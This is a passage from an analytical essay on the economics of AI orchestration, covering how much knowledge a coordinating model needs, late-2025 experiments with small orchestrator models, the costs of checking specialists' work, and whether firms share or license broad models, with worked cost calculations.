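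In one estimate, each extra point of relevance for a basic science went with $189,000 more in yearly research spending for a unit with $100 million in sales, and each extra point for an applied science with $80,000 less. This fits the theory, but firms may also spend more where basic science matters because it offers them more to discover. Somewhat better evidence comes from chemicals and electrical equipment, where firms did more research if their rivals' findings leaked out more easily. Economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research. However, the effect was not quite significant by one of the three statistical methods.

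### Why engine makers know more than they make

Firms that buy a part may also need to know a lot about it. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm*, studied the development of aircraft engine control systems. They concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need more knowledge than their own production requires, because the technologies develop at different speeds and parts can affect each other in ways nobody predicted. For example, if a supplier offered a faster electronic controller, the engine maker would have to work out how it affected the rest of the engine.

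In an earlier study of the same industry, Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers knew how the components they bought worked internally, as well as how they fitted together. He argued that they needed this knowledge to specify, assess, test and integrate the parts. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, added that dividing a product into modules does not by itself coordinate the suppliers' knowledge, in both aircraft engines and chemical plants. Drexler, by contrast, expected whoever coordinates a chemical company to need only a small part of what each specialist knows.

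This is compatible with Grant's account of ordinary bearings, which a pump company can buy without knowing how to harden steel. A catalogue is enough if the parts interact only in ways it describes. Engines are an extreme case. Their parts interact strongly and a failure can kill people, so engine makers probably keep more knowledge than most buyers need.

### Four steps for an orchestrator

Prencipe's list is close to what an orchestrator does. It has to split the task, choose a specialist for each part, state the request and judge the answer, and these steps call for different knowledge.

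To split the toolmaker's contract, the orchestrator has to know which parts affect each other, such as the clause on price rises and the payment schedule. It can choose a translator without knowing Spanish, as long as it has a record of which translators do well on legal Spanish. To write a request, it has to know what the specialist would otherwise get wrong by guessing.

Of a coordinator's tasks, judging the work varies most in how much knowledge it requires. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors of a large number, but checking a Spanish legal translation takes nearly as much knowledge of Spanish as writing one.

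Suppose the contract sets a first payment of £100,000 and makes each later payment 3 per cent higher than the one before. The spreadsheet service mistakenly adds 3 per cent of the first payment every time, and returns £100,000, £103,000, £106,000, £109,000 and £112,000. These add up to £530,000, but the correct total is £530,914. An orchestrator that only counts the payments and checks the addition will accept the schedule, and the toolmaker will lose £914. One that understands compound rises can divide each payment by the previous one, find that the third is only 2.9 per cent above the second, and send the schedule back. But this check takes four divisions, and calculating the schedule takes four multiplications, so checking the answer is no less work than producing it.

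If the orchestrator itself had misread the clause and asked for £3,000 more each year, the service would have returned the same wrong schedule. The orchestrator would have accepted it even after a careful check, because the schedule matched the request.

A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a specialist is right with probability q, and the checker rejects wrong answers with probability d and right ones with probability f. If the specialist tries once more after a rejection, and the orchestrator accepts the second attempt unchecked, the final answer is right with probability

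q · [1 + (1 − q)(d − f)].

With q at 0.9, d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, accuracy rises from 90 to 96.3 per cent. If d is only 0.3, it rises to 91.8. A checker that rejects right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve accuracy but still uses extra attempts, and one that rejects right answers more often lowers it. The formula assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, which is more likely if it comes from a different model.

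### Small models in charge of large ones

In three experiments from late 2025, small trained models directed much larger ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so the differences between arrangements matter more than the absolute scores.

The smallest coordinator, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, has about 0.6 billion weights. In *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), it reads the conversation so far and decides which of seven models should go next, and whether that model should plan, do the work or check it. It writes nothing itself. The process stops when a model in the checking role accepts the answer, or after five turns.

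They trained fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's weights, using an evolutionary method. A program makes slightly different copies of the coordinator, scores each by how many questions the whole system gets right, and averages the best copies to start the next round.

With a tight limit on answer length, the system averaged 70.4 per cent on four tests, compared with 66.0 per cent when GPT-5 took every turn. Without the limit, it solved 86.2 per cent of 175 programming problems and GPT-5 solved 83.8 per cent, a difference of about four problems. But the system wrote an average of 2,853 tokens per mathematics question and 1,999 per programming problem, compared with 221 and 1,207 for GPT-5 working alone. On a test of general knowledge, a vote among five answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the system.

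*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Sakana coordinator, a model with 7 billion weights that also writes the requests. It reads the question and writes a plan of up to five steps that sets which model does each step, what that model should do and which earlier answers it can see. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan got a reward of 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if the answer was wrong and 0 if a program couldn't read the plan.

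It averaged 77.3 per cent on seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model. Its plans averaged three steps. Nielsen and colleagues compared its cost with that of other ways of combining models, but not with that of one call to GPT-5. Like the smaller coordinator's results, these are better evidence that coordination can improve answers than that it saves money.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion weights. It learned to choose the same three models as the larger version but did worse on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to its weaker requests. If they are right, writing a good request takes more knowledge than choosing which model to ask.

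Only the third experiment included cost in the training. In *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion weights to call on web search, a program that runs code, and several other models, including GPT-5. A wrong final answer earned no reward, and a right one earned more if the system had spent less money and time and followed the user's preferences about tools. Each training problem offered a different selection of tools, sometimes at different prices, so the model couldn't just memorize which one to use.

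The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. The last row is NVIDIA's trained model, and the others are existing models that received instructions but no special training. The cost is an average over this test and another.

| Model in charge | Score with only search, code and similar tools (%) | Score when it can also call other models (%) | Cost per question when it can (US cents) |
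|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | 37.1 | 9.2 |

This is close to the test of putting weaker and weaker models in charge of the same services. If a coordinator needed nearly as much knowledge as its specialists, the scores in the third column would rise and fall with those in the second. Qwen3-8B, which answered fewer than one question in twenty with basic tools, did better as a coordinator than models six and nine times its size. GPT-5 was by far the best with basic tools but nearly the worst as a coordinator, because it was bad at judging what each specialist knew and gave most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

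The untrained Qwen3-8B did the opposite, sending so much to GPT-5 that it cost nearly as much as the 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools. The model NVIDIA trained from Qwen3-8B cost less than a third of that and scored higher.

Su and colleagues' model also beat GPT-5 on two other tests. On one of them, it scored 80.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 77.7 in their own run, but GPT-5's published score is 84.2, so the model's lead there may depend on how they set up the test.

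The trained model also depends heavily on the models available to it. When Su and colleagues replaced them with models it had not seen in training and left out GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0 and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than the other coordinators given the same replacements. These results suggest that it could use descriptions of unfamiliar models, but that much of the know-how was in GPT-5.

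### Where coordinators fail

A coordinator can do worse than no coordination. Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the models and roles without training for the job. In their table it averaged 53.8 per cent, against 63.0 when Gemini took every turn itself. Their text instead gives 64.1 for the same coordinator, which would be about equal to Gemini alone but still well below the trained coordinator. RouterDC, an existing program for choosing models, scored 28 per cent on a test of practical reasoning, where choosing at random scored 32.

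These failures concern choosing, and the evidence on judging is weaker because neither Sakana system relies on the small coordinator to check answers. In the smaller system, the coordinator decides when to check an answer, but a larger model does the checking. When Xu and colleagues removed the choice of roles, the mathematics score fell from 88 to 82 per cent, but this removed planning as well as checking. In the larger system, the coordinator can request a check, and it learned to do so only later in training.

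None of the three experiments varied the checker while keeping the other models the same, so we can't tell from them how weak a checker can be before it stops helping. A small model that accepts impossible requests, like the one that switched something on when users named a device they didn't have, seems a poor choice of checker.

### When checking costs more than it saves

The cost of checking can decide whether specialists are worthwhile. Let a large model cost g for each step of a task, a small specialist s and the orchestrator o. The orchestrator sends a share h of the steps to the large model and the rest to specialists, and pays v to have the large model check each specialist's answer. The average cost of a step is

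o + h·g + (1 − h)(s + v).

Suppose g is 10 pence, s is 1 penny, o is half a penny and h is 0.4. Without checks, a step costs 5.1 pence on average instead of 10. If a check costs 2 pence, the average rises to 6.3. If it costs 9, the average is 10.5, and the developer would do better to use the large model for everything. In this example, the saving disappears once a check costs about 8.2 pence, four fifths of the cost of doing the step with the large model.

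Programming is therefore a good job for specialists if tests already exist, because running them takes very little compute. Calculating the payment schedule is a bad one unless the specialist is very reliable, because checking it takes as long as calculating it. Legal translation is in between, because reading a translation is quicker than writing one but takes the same knowledge.

Ngo seems right that a system needs broad knowledge to handle any task it is given. But the coordinator doesn't need to have that knowledge if it can call a broad model for the few steps that require it. In all three experiments the coordinator could call general models, so the results don't show that a small coordinator could manage with only narrow specialists.

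An AI developer can pay for GPT-5's knowledge one question at a time, while an engine maker has to employ its experts all year to have them when a problem arises. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying absorptive capacity also apply less strongly to the developer, because an outside model can read the whole record of a job in seconds, while a new engineer might need months to learn a firm's habits. But an outside model will miss agreements that nobody wrote down. If the toolmaker promised the buyer over the phone to hold the price for two years, even the best outside checker would approve a schedule that raised it in the second year.

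## One model licensed to many firms: market evidence and a cost calculation

A developer who pays per query to use GPT-5 shares the model's weights, without owning them, with many other customers. Around 1980, economists studied whether companies that share a resource in this way should merge, as part of asking why one firm makes several products.

### Economies of scope

Economies of scope exist when making two products together costs less than making them separately:

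C(x, y) < C(x) + C(y).

C(x) is the cost of making an amount x of one product alone, C(y) is the cost of making an amount y of another product alone, and C(x, y) is the cost of making both together. Suppose that training a drafting model costs $3 million, training an equally good translation model costs another $3 million, and training one model that does both jobs costs $4 million. The economy of scope is C(x) + C(y) − C(x, y), which is $2 million here. Economies of scope usually come from an input that several products can share. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) gives the examples of a machine that can make several products, managers who oversee several product lines, and advertising for a common brand.

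David Teece argued in 1980 and 1982 that such savings explain why people produce things together, but not why a single firm should do it. *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy* (Klein and Lien, 2009) sets out his reasoning. Many inputs, such as trucks, lose value if divided. A company whose truck stands idle for half the week can start a second business to use it, but it can also rent the truck out. Similarly, the drafting company and the translation company could each pay $2 million towards the joint model and save $1 million. If they don't, writing and enforcing the agreement must cost more than the $2 million they would save together. If such agreements cost little, a company that does both jobs may be at a disadvantage, because it is more complex to run and gives its staff weaker incentives.

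*Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm* (Teece 2003, a reprint of the 1982 article) describes organizational knowledge as tacit and as fungible, meaning that a firm can use it for more than one product. A firm with more know-how than its present products need therefore has a reason to add products, because selling the use of that know-how to others is often costly. The argument requires both that the know-how be usable for other products and that it be costly to sell. If AI developers can license a broad model cheaply, economies of scope favour one model with many customers but give those customers no reason to merge.

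### How much firms gain from breadth

The best direct data on shared inputs come from the 1970s. Between 1974 and 1977 the US Federal Trade Commission made more than 400 of the largest American manufacturers report their costs for each line of business, along with any costs they couldn't assign to one line. In response, 180 corporations sued to stop the requirement. The average firm had about ten lines of business, and only 8 per cent had just one in manufacturing.

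Koh and Raval estimated from these reports that halving a firm's shared capital and management would reduce its revenue by 3.4 per cent on average. The reduction would be 2.3 per cent for firms with two or three lines of business and 4.0 per cent for firms with ten or more. They also simulated mergers between firms with no lines in common and found that pooling their shared inputs raised total revenue by 1.5 to 2.4 per cent.

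These gains are modest but could matter to a firm with thin profits. They are a poor guide to the gains from sharing know-how, though, because the shared inputs in the study were capital and spending on management and marketing. If an engineer's experience with one product made her better at designing another, the study would not count that experience as a shared input. The estimates also come from factories, where most of the steel and labour goes into one product at a time. A broad AI model is a much larger part of the cost of the services built on it than shared inputs are of a factory's costs, so the savings from sharing it could be much larger.

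The number of industries a firm operates in is easier to count, but it is weaker evidence. Klein and Lien report that firms with a single business fell from 42.0 per cent of the Fortune 500 in 1949 to 14.4 per cent in 1974, while firms with unrelated businesses rose from 4.1 to 20.7 per cent. Making typewriters and making frozen food, for example, have little know-how in common. Klein and Lien discuss another explanation for such combinations, that headquarters may divide money among its businesses better than banks and shareholders would because it knows more about them. A firm can therefore become broader for reasons unrelated to economies of scope.

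### Why a model is easier to sell than know-how

Teece (2015), in *Intangible Assets and a Theory of Heterogeneous Firms*, explains why there are few good markets for know-how. Know-how is hard to value, its legal protection is narrow and often vague, and it can be costly to transfer after the sale. Its value often depends on what else the buyer owns. Sometimes a buyer can get it only by acquiring the company that has it and then persuading the important people to stay.

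Access to a trained model avoids several of these problems. A developer can sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive answers. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The table compares both methods against Teece's obstacles.

| Obstacle to selling know-how | Access through an API | Weights to download |
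|---|---|---|
| The buyer can't easily value it | The buyer can test the model on its own work for a few dollars | The buyer can test it for the cost of the computation |
| Teaching the buyer is expensive | The buyer only has to learn to make good requests | The buyer also needs machines and staff to run the model |
| The seller can't easily control its use | The seller keeps the weights, though customers may imitate the answers | The seller has only the terms of its licence |
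| It is worth little without the buyer's other assets | The buyer still needs its own data, checks and customers | The same |

Fine-tuning helps with the last obstacle. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers of commercial models let other firms train the models further on their own data. An insurance company can add its knowledge of claims to a model whose developer knows nothing about insurance, without either firm buying the other.

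Teece also pointed out that know-how may be worth less to its users if they compete with each other. Likewise, if every insurer licenses the same AI model, the model may make all of them more efficient without giving any of them an advantage. An insurer that wants an advantage has to get it from something it doesn't share, such as its claims records, so it has a reason to be careful about who sees them.

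### What remains hard to license

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, studied companies that sell specialized AI products for work such as accounting and law, and the general agents that increasingly stand between those companies and their customers. They report that, under the business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, customers' data is not used for training by default. This removes much of the risk that a model's owner will learn a customer's know-how and sell it to a rival. But the protection may not cover staff who use personal accounts without permission. The owner of a general agent can also learn which outside tools people use most, and where those tools fail, without any training. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the owner has gone beyond such observation and learned from a customer's data.

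Dependence on the provider is another drawback. Many specialized companies connect to general agents through open protocols, without a negotiated contract. Others have negotiated partnerships, such as the link between Anthropic and Thomson Reuters' legal product, CoCounsel, and some share revenue with the provider. These arrangements can change quickly. In 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let outside companies offer services inside ChatGPT, and later withdrew them. In 2025 it launched a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee, but by 2026 it was steering most developers towards checkouts outside it. Open protocols make it easier to connect to an agent, but Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the agent's owner can still rank a company's service lower or build a substitute. This is a mild version of the dependence that worried Williamson, and a company can reduce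 it by making its product work with several agents.

Accountability is probably the hardest thing to license. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that a customer can buy an AI service as a component if its results are easy to check and responsibility for them can pass to someone else. Otherwise, the accountable organization should keep control of the evidence, the review and the signature. An accounting firm could buy a service that reads totals from invoices, since a clerk can check a few against the originals. It can't buy an audit opinion in the same way, because a licensed accountant has to sign it and be able to defend it. The theory is sensible, but Hydari and Muzaffar support it with illustrations and have not tested it on a sample of firms.

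Their argument concerns the finished service more than the model. The accounting firm can license a general model for every step of the audit, as long as its own staff check the work and keep the records. Accountability therefore gives accountants and lawyers a reason to keep running their own firms while using the same model. It is also a reason to doubt that the owner of a broad model will take over each profession, unless the owner also hires the professionals and accepts their liabilities.

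Trust is also harder to establish when many firms rely on one model, because they may all fail at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent in different firms will make correlated mistakes. They cite the crash of May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A bank that chooses the cheapest good model has little reason to consider that its competitors have chosen the same one, because others would bear part of the cost of a shared failure.

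### Will firms get narrower or broader?

Cheaper coordination could make firms smaller, by making it easier to buy from outsiders, or larger, by making it easier to manage more work inside. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect many firms to get narrower. They disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds software for this kind of system.

Their argument starts from the cost of connecting services, which no longer grows with the number of pairs if every service uses one standard protocol. The main remaining cost is checking the work, which they write for one task as

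b·k^γ + d·q·k².

Here k is the number of services that work on the task, and b and d are the costs of two kinds of check. Checks of each service's own work cost b·k^γ, and γ is below 1 if developers can reuse the same tests for many services. The other term covers tasks in which the services' results must agree with each other, and q is the probability that a task is of this kind. Suppose b is 10 cents, d is 5 cents, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1. Checking then costs 28 cents for a task with four services and 168 cents for a task with 16, so four times as many services cost six times as much to check. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect separate services to do well when mistakes are easy to reverse, as in research or drafting, and badly when the parts must always agree, as in a bank's ledger.

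They predict that adding a service should take about the same amount of work however many already exist, and that the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of services grows. They have tested neither prediction, though companies could do so with their own records, and they offer only anecdotal support, such as how quickly developers can connect new tools through the Model Context Protocol.

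Klein and Wieczorek expect large firms to break up where rules and methods change quickly, as in law and software, and to grow where knowledge is stable, as in logistics. Suppose, for example, that keeping a tax system up to date costs $1 million a year. A company with 10,000 tax returns pays $100 for each, while a specialist that serves 100 such companies pays $1. But this saving favors buying from whoever serves the most customers. That could be a small tax specialist or the developer of a general model, who spreads the cost of updates over more customers than anyone else.

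Richard Langlois had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about stable and changing industries. *Capabilities and Coherence in Firms and Markets* (Langlois, 1993) treats the costs of contracting as mainly a short-run problem caused by change and uncertainty. Once production settles into a routine, contracts are easy to write and buyers know what to expect. This implies that markets should work best where knowledge is stable, and that firms have the advantage where it is changing. Both arguments could be right about different kinds of change. A new tax rate affects only the tax calculation, so an outside specialist can deal with it alone. A new accounting standard might alter contracts, invoices and ledgers together, and Nickerson and Zenger thought firms were better suited to this sort of change.

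Hadfield and Koh describe how firms might instead become much broader. They note that many limits on a firm's growth seem to come from human nature, such as slow communication and a dislike of work. If AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and apply what they learn in one industry to another, a firm could manage a far wider range of businesses. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine or split up their capabilities. As it becomes cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm and different markets come to need similar ones, the economy in the model changes suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate in many industries.

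Teece's argument points to a gap in this forecast. The owner of a model that is good at insurance, law and logistics could enter all three industries, but it could also license the model to existing insurers, law firms and carriers, which already have customers and permits. Transfer between tasks makes the model broad in either case, so it doesn't by itself give the owner a reason to enter. The owner does have a reason if licensing would give away too much, or if its agents are also better than the existing managers at running a whole company. Hadfield and Koh raise the second possibility, since lower coordination costs are part of their argument, but it is a much stronger assumption than transfer learning.

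Neither forecast has much evidence behind it yet. Klein and Wieczorek mention WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014. It is a good example of how few people a software company needs, but it also shows that a small, efficient company can still end up inside a much larger one.

### When sharing the base pays

The calculation covers the cost of building the systems and the cost of running them. All figures are invented unless the text names a source.

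As in Barnett's argument about foundation models, suppose a developer needs n specialized systems and can either train each from nothing for S or train a broad base model for F and adapt it to each job for a. The totals are nS and F + na, so the shared base is cheaper if

n > F / (S − a).

Let F be $100 million, S be $5 million and a be $200,000. The shared base is cheaper from the 21st system onwards. For 1,000 systems it costs $300 million, compared with $5 billion for separate training. In Barnett's example the base paid for itself with the second task, but only because he assumed that it cost slightly less than a single specialist. More realistically, a broad model costs many times as much as a narrow one, but the saving is still very large if there are enough uses.

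Few companies have 21 uses. A company that needs five systems would train them separately for $25 million rather than build and adapt its own base for $101 million. But 200 such companies need 1,000 systems between them. If they all license one base and share its cost equally, each pays $500,000 for the base and $1 million for five adaptations, saving $23.5 million without merging. Merging would be better only if licensing cost each company more than this $1.5 million, or if a merger brought some other gain.

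### When a specialist repays its cost

An ordinary software company can serve one more user at almost no cost. Klein and Wieczorek point out that AI companies can't, because every answer uses computation. A customer with a lot of work may therefore want a smaller model. Suppose that the general model costs g for each task and a specialist costs s, and that adapting the specialist costs a. The specialist has repaid its cost after

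q* = a / (g − s)

tasks. With a at $200,000, g at 2 cents and s at 0.4 cents, q* is 12.5 million. Adaptations don't last forever, since general models improve. If the specialist is out of date after 18 months, the customer needs about 23,000 tasks a day to get its money back.

Passing work to a specialist also has a cost, which the formula should include in s. Li found that a single agent used about half as many tokens as a team, so one could assume that the specialist's token use doubles. The cost is higher still if the general model has to write each request and check each answer. The table applies the formula to several cases, each with an adaptation cost of $200,000. The last four rows use costs reported in two 2026 papers, converted to cents per task.

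| Case | General model (cents) | Specialist, with any overhead (cents) | Tasks needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.0 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| Specialist uses twice the tokens | 2.0 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| General model also spends 1 cent on requests and checks | 2.0 | 1.4 | 33.3 |
| Both models become 90 per cent cheaper | 0.2 | 0.04 | 125 |
| *AgentFloor*, small model on a desktop computer | 3.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
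| *AgentFloor*, small model on a rented processor | 3.3 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, against the dearer general model | 1.28 | 0.72 | 35.7 |
| *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, against the cheaper general model | 1.10 | 0.72 | 52.6 |

Falling prices weaken the case for specialized models. If both models become ten times cheaper, the specialized model is still five times cheaper than the general one, but it has to do ten times as much work to recover the same adaptation cost. That cost would have to fall just as fast to offset this, and much of it is probably the time of the people who collect examples and test the results.

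Payback times based on the costs in the two papers differ greatly. A company that handles a million customer requests a week would recover the cost of the desktop model in *AgentFloor* in under two months, though that model had no special training and the customer may not need to pay for any. At 10,000 cases a year, recovering the cost of the medical system in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* would take between 3,600 and 5,300 years.

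Small differences in quality can matter more than any of these costs. Suppose the specialist makes one more mistake than the general model in every 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $10 to fix. This adds 1 cent to the average cost of a task and raises q* from 12.5 million to 33.3 million. With two more mistakes per 1,000 tasks, the specialist never repays its cost. With one fewer, q* falls to about 7.7 million. A customer with a million tasks should therefore usually measure how often each model is wrong, and what a mistake costs, before comparing prices.

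### What the customer pays and what the model costs

The general model normally sells for more than it costs to run, because its developer has to recover the cost of training. This can lead a customer to build a specialist that it would not build if it owned the general model. Suppose the general model sells for 2 cents a task but costs its developer 0.8 cents to run. A customer with 20 million tasks would pay $400,000 for the general model or $280,000 for a specialist, including the adaptation, so it builds the specialist. The general model could have done the same work for $160,000 in running costs. The customer saves $120,000, but the two companies together spend $120,000 more than they needed to.

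A company that owned both the model and the customer's business would compare only running costs, and would build the specialist only if it had more than 50 million tasks. This reason for common ownership does not depend on opportunism or on difficulty in teaching. However, a discount could also keep the customer from building the specialist. If the developer offered this customer a price of 1.2 cents, the customer would pay $240,000 and keep the general model, and the developer would earn $80,000 more than its running costs. The developer has to know roughly what the customer's alternative would cost and avoid giving everyone else the same discount, or it may not recover the cost of training. At these figures, building a specialist unnecessarily never wastes more than $150,000, which would rarely justify buying a company.
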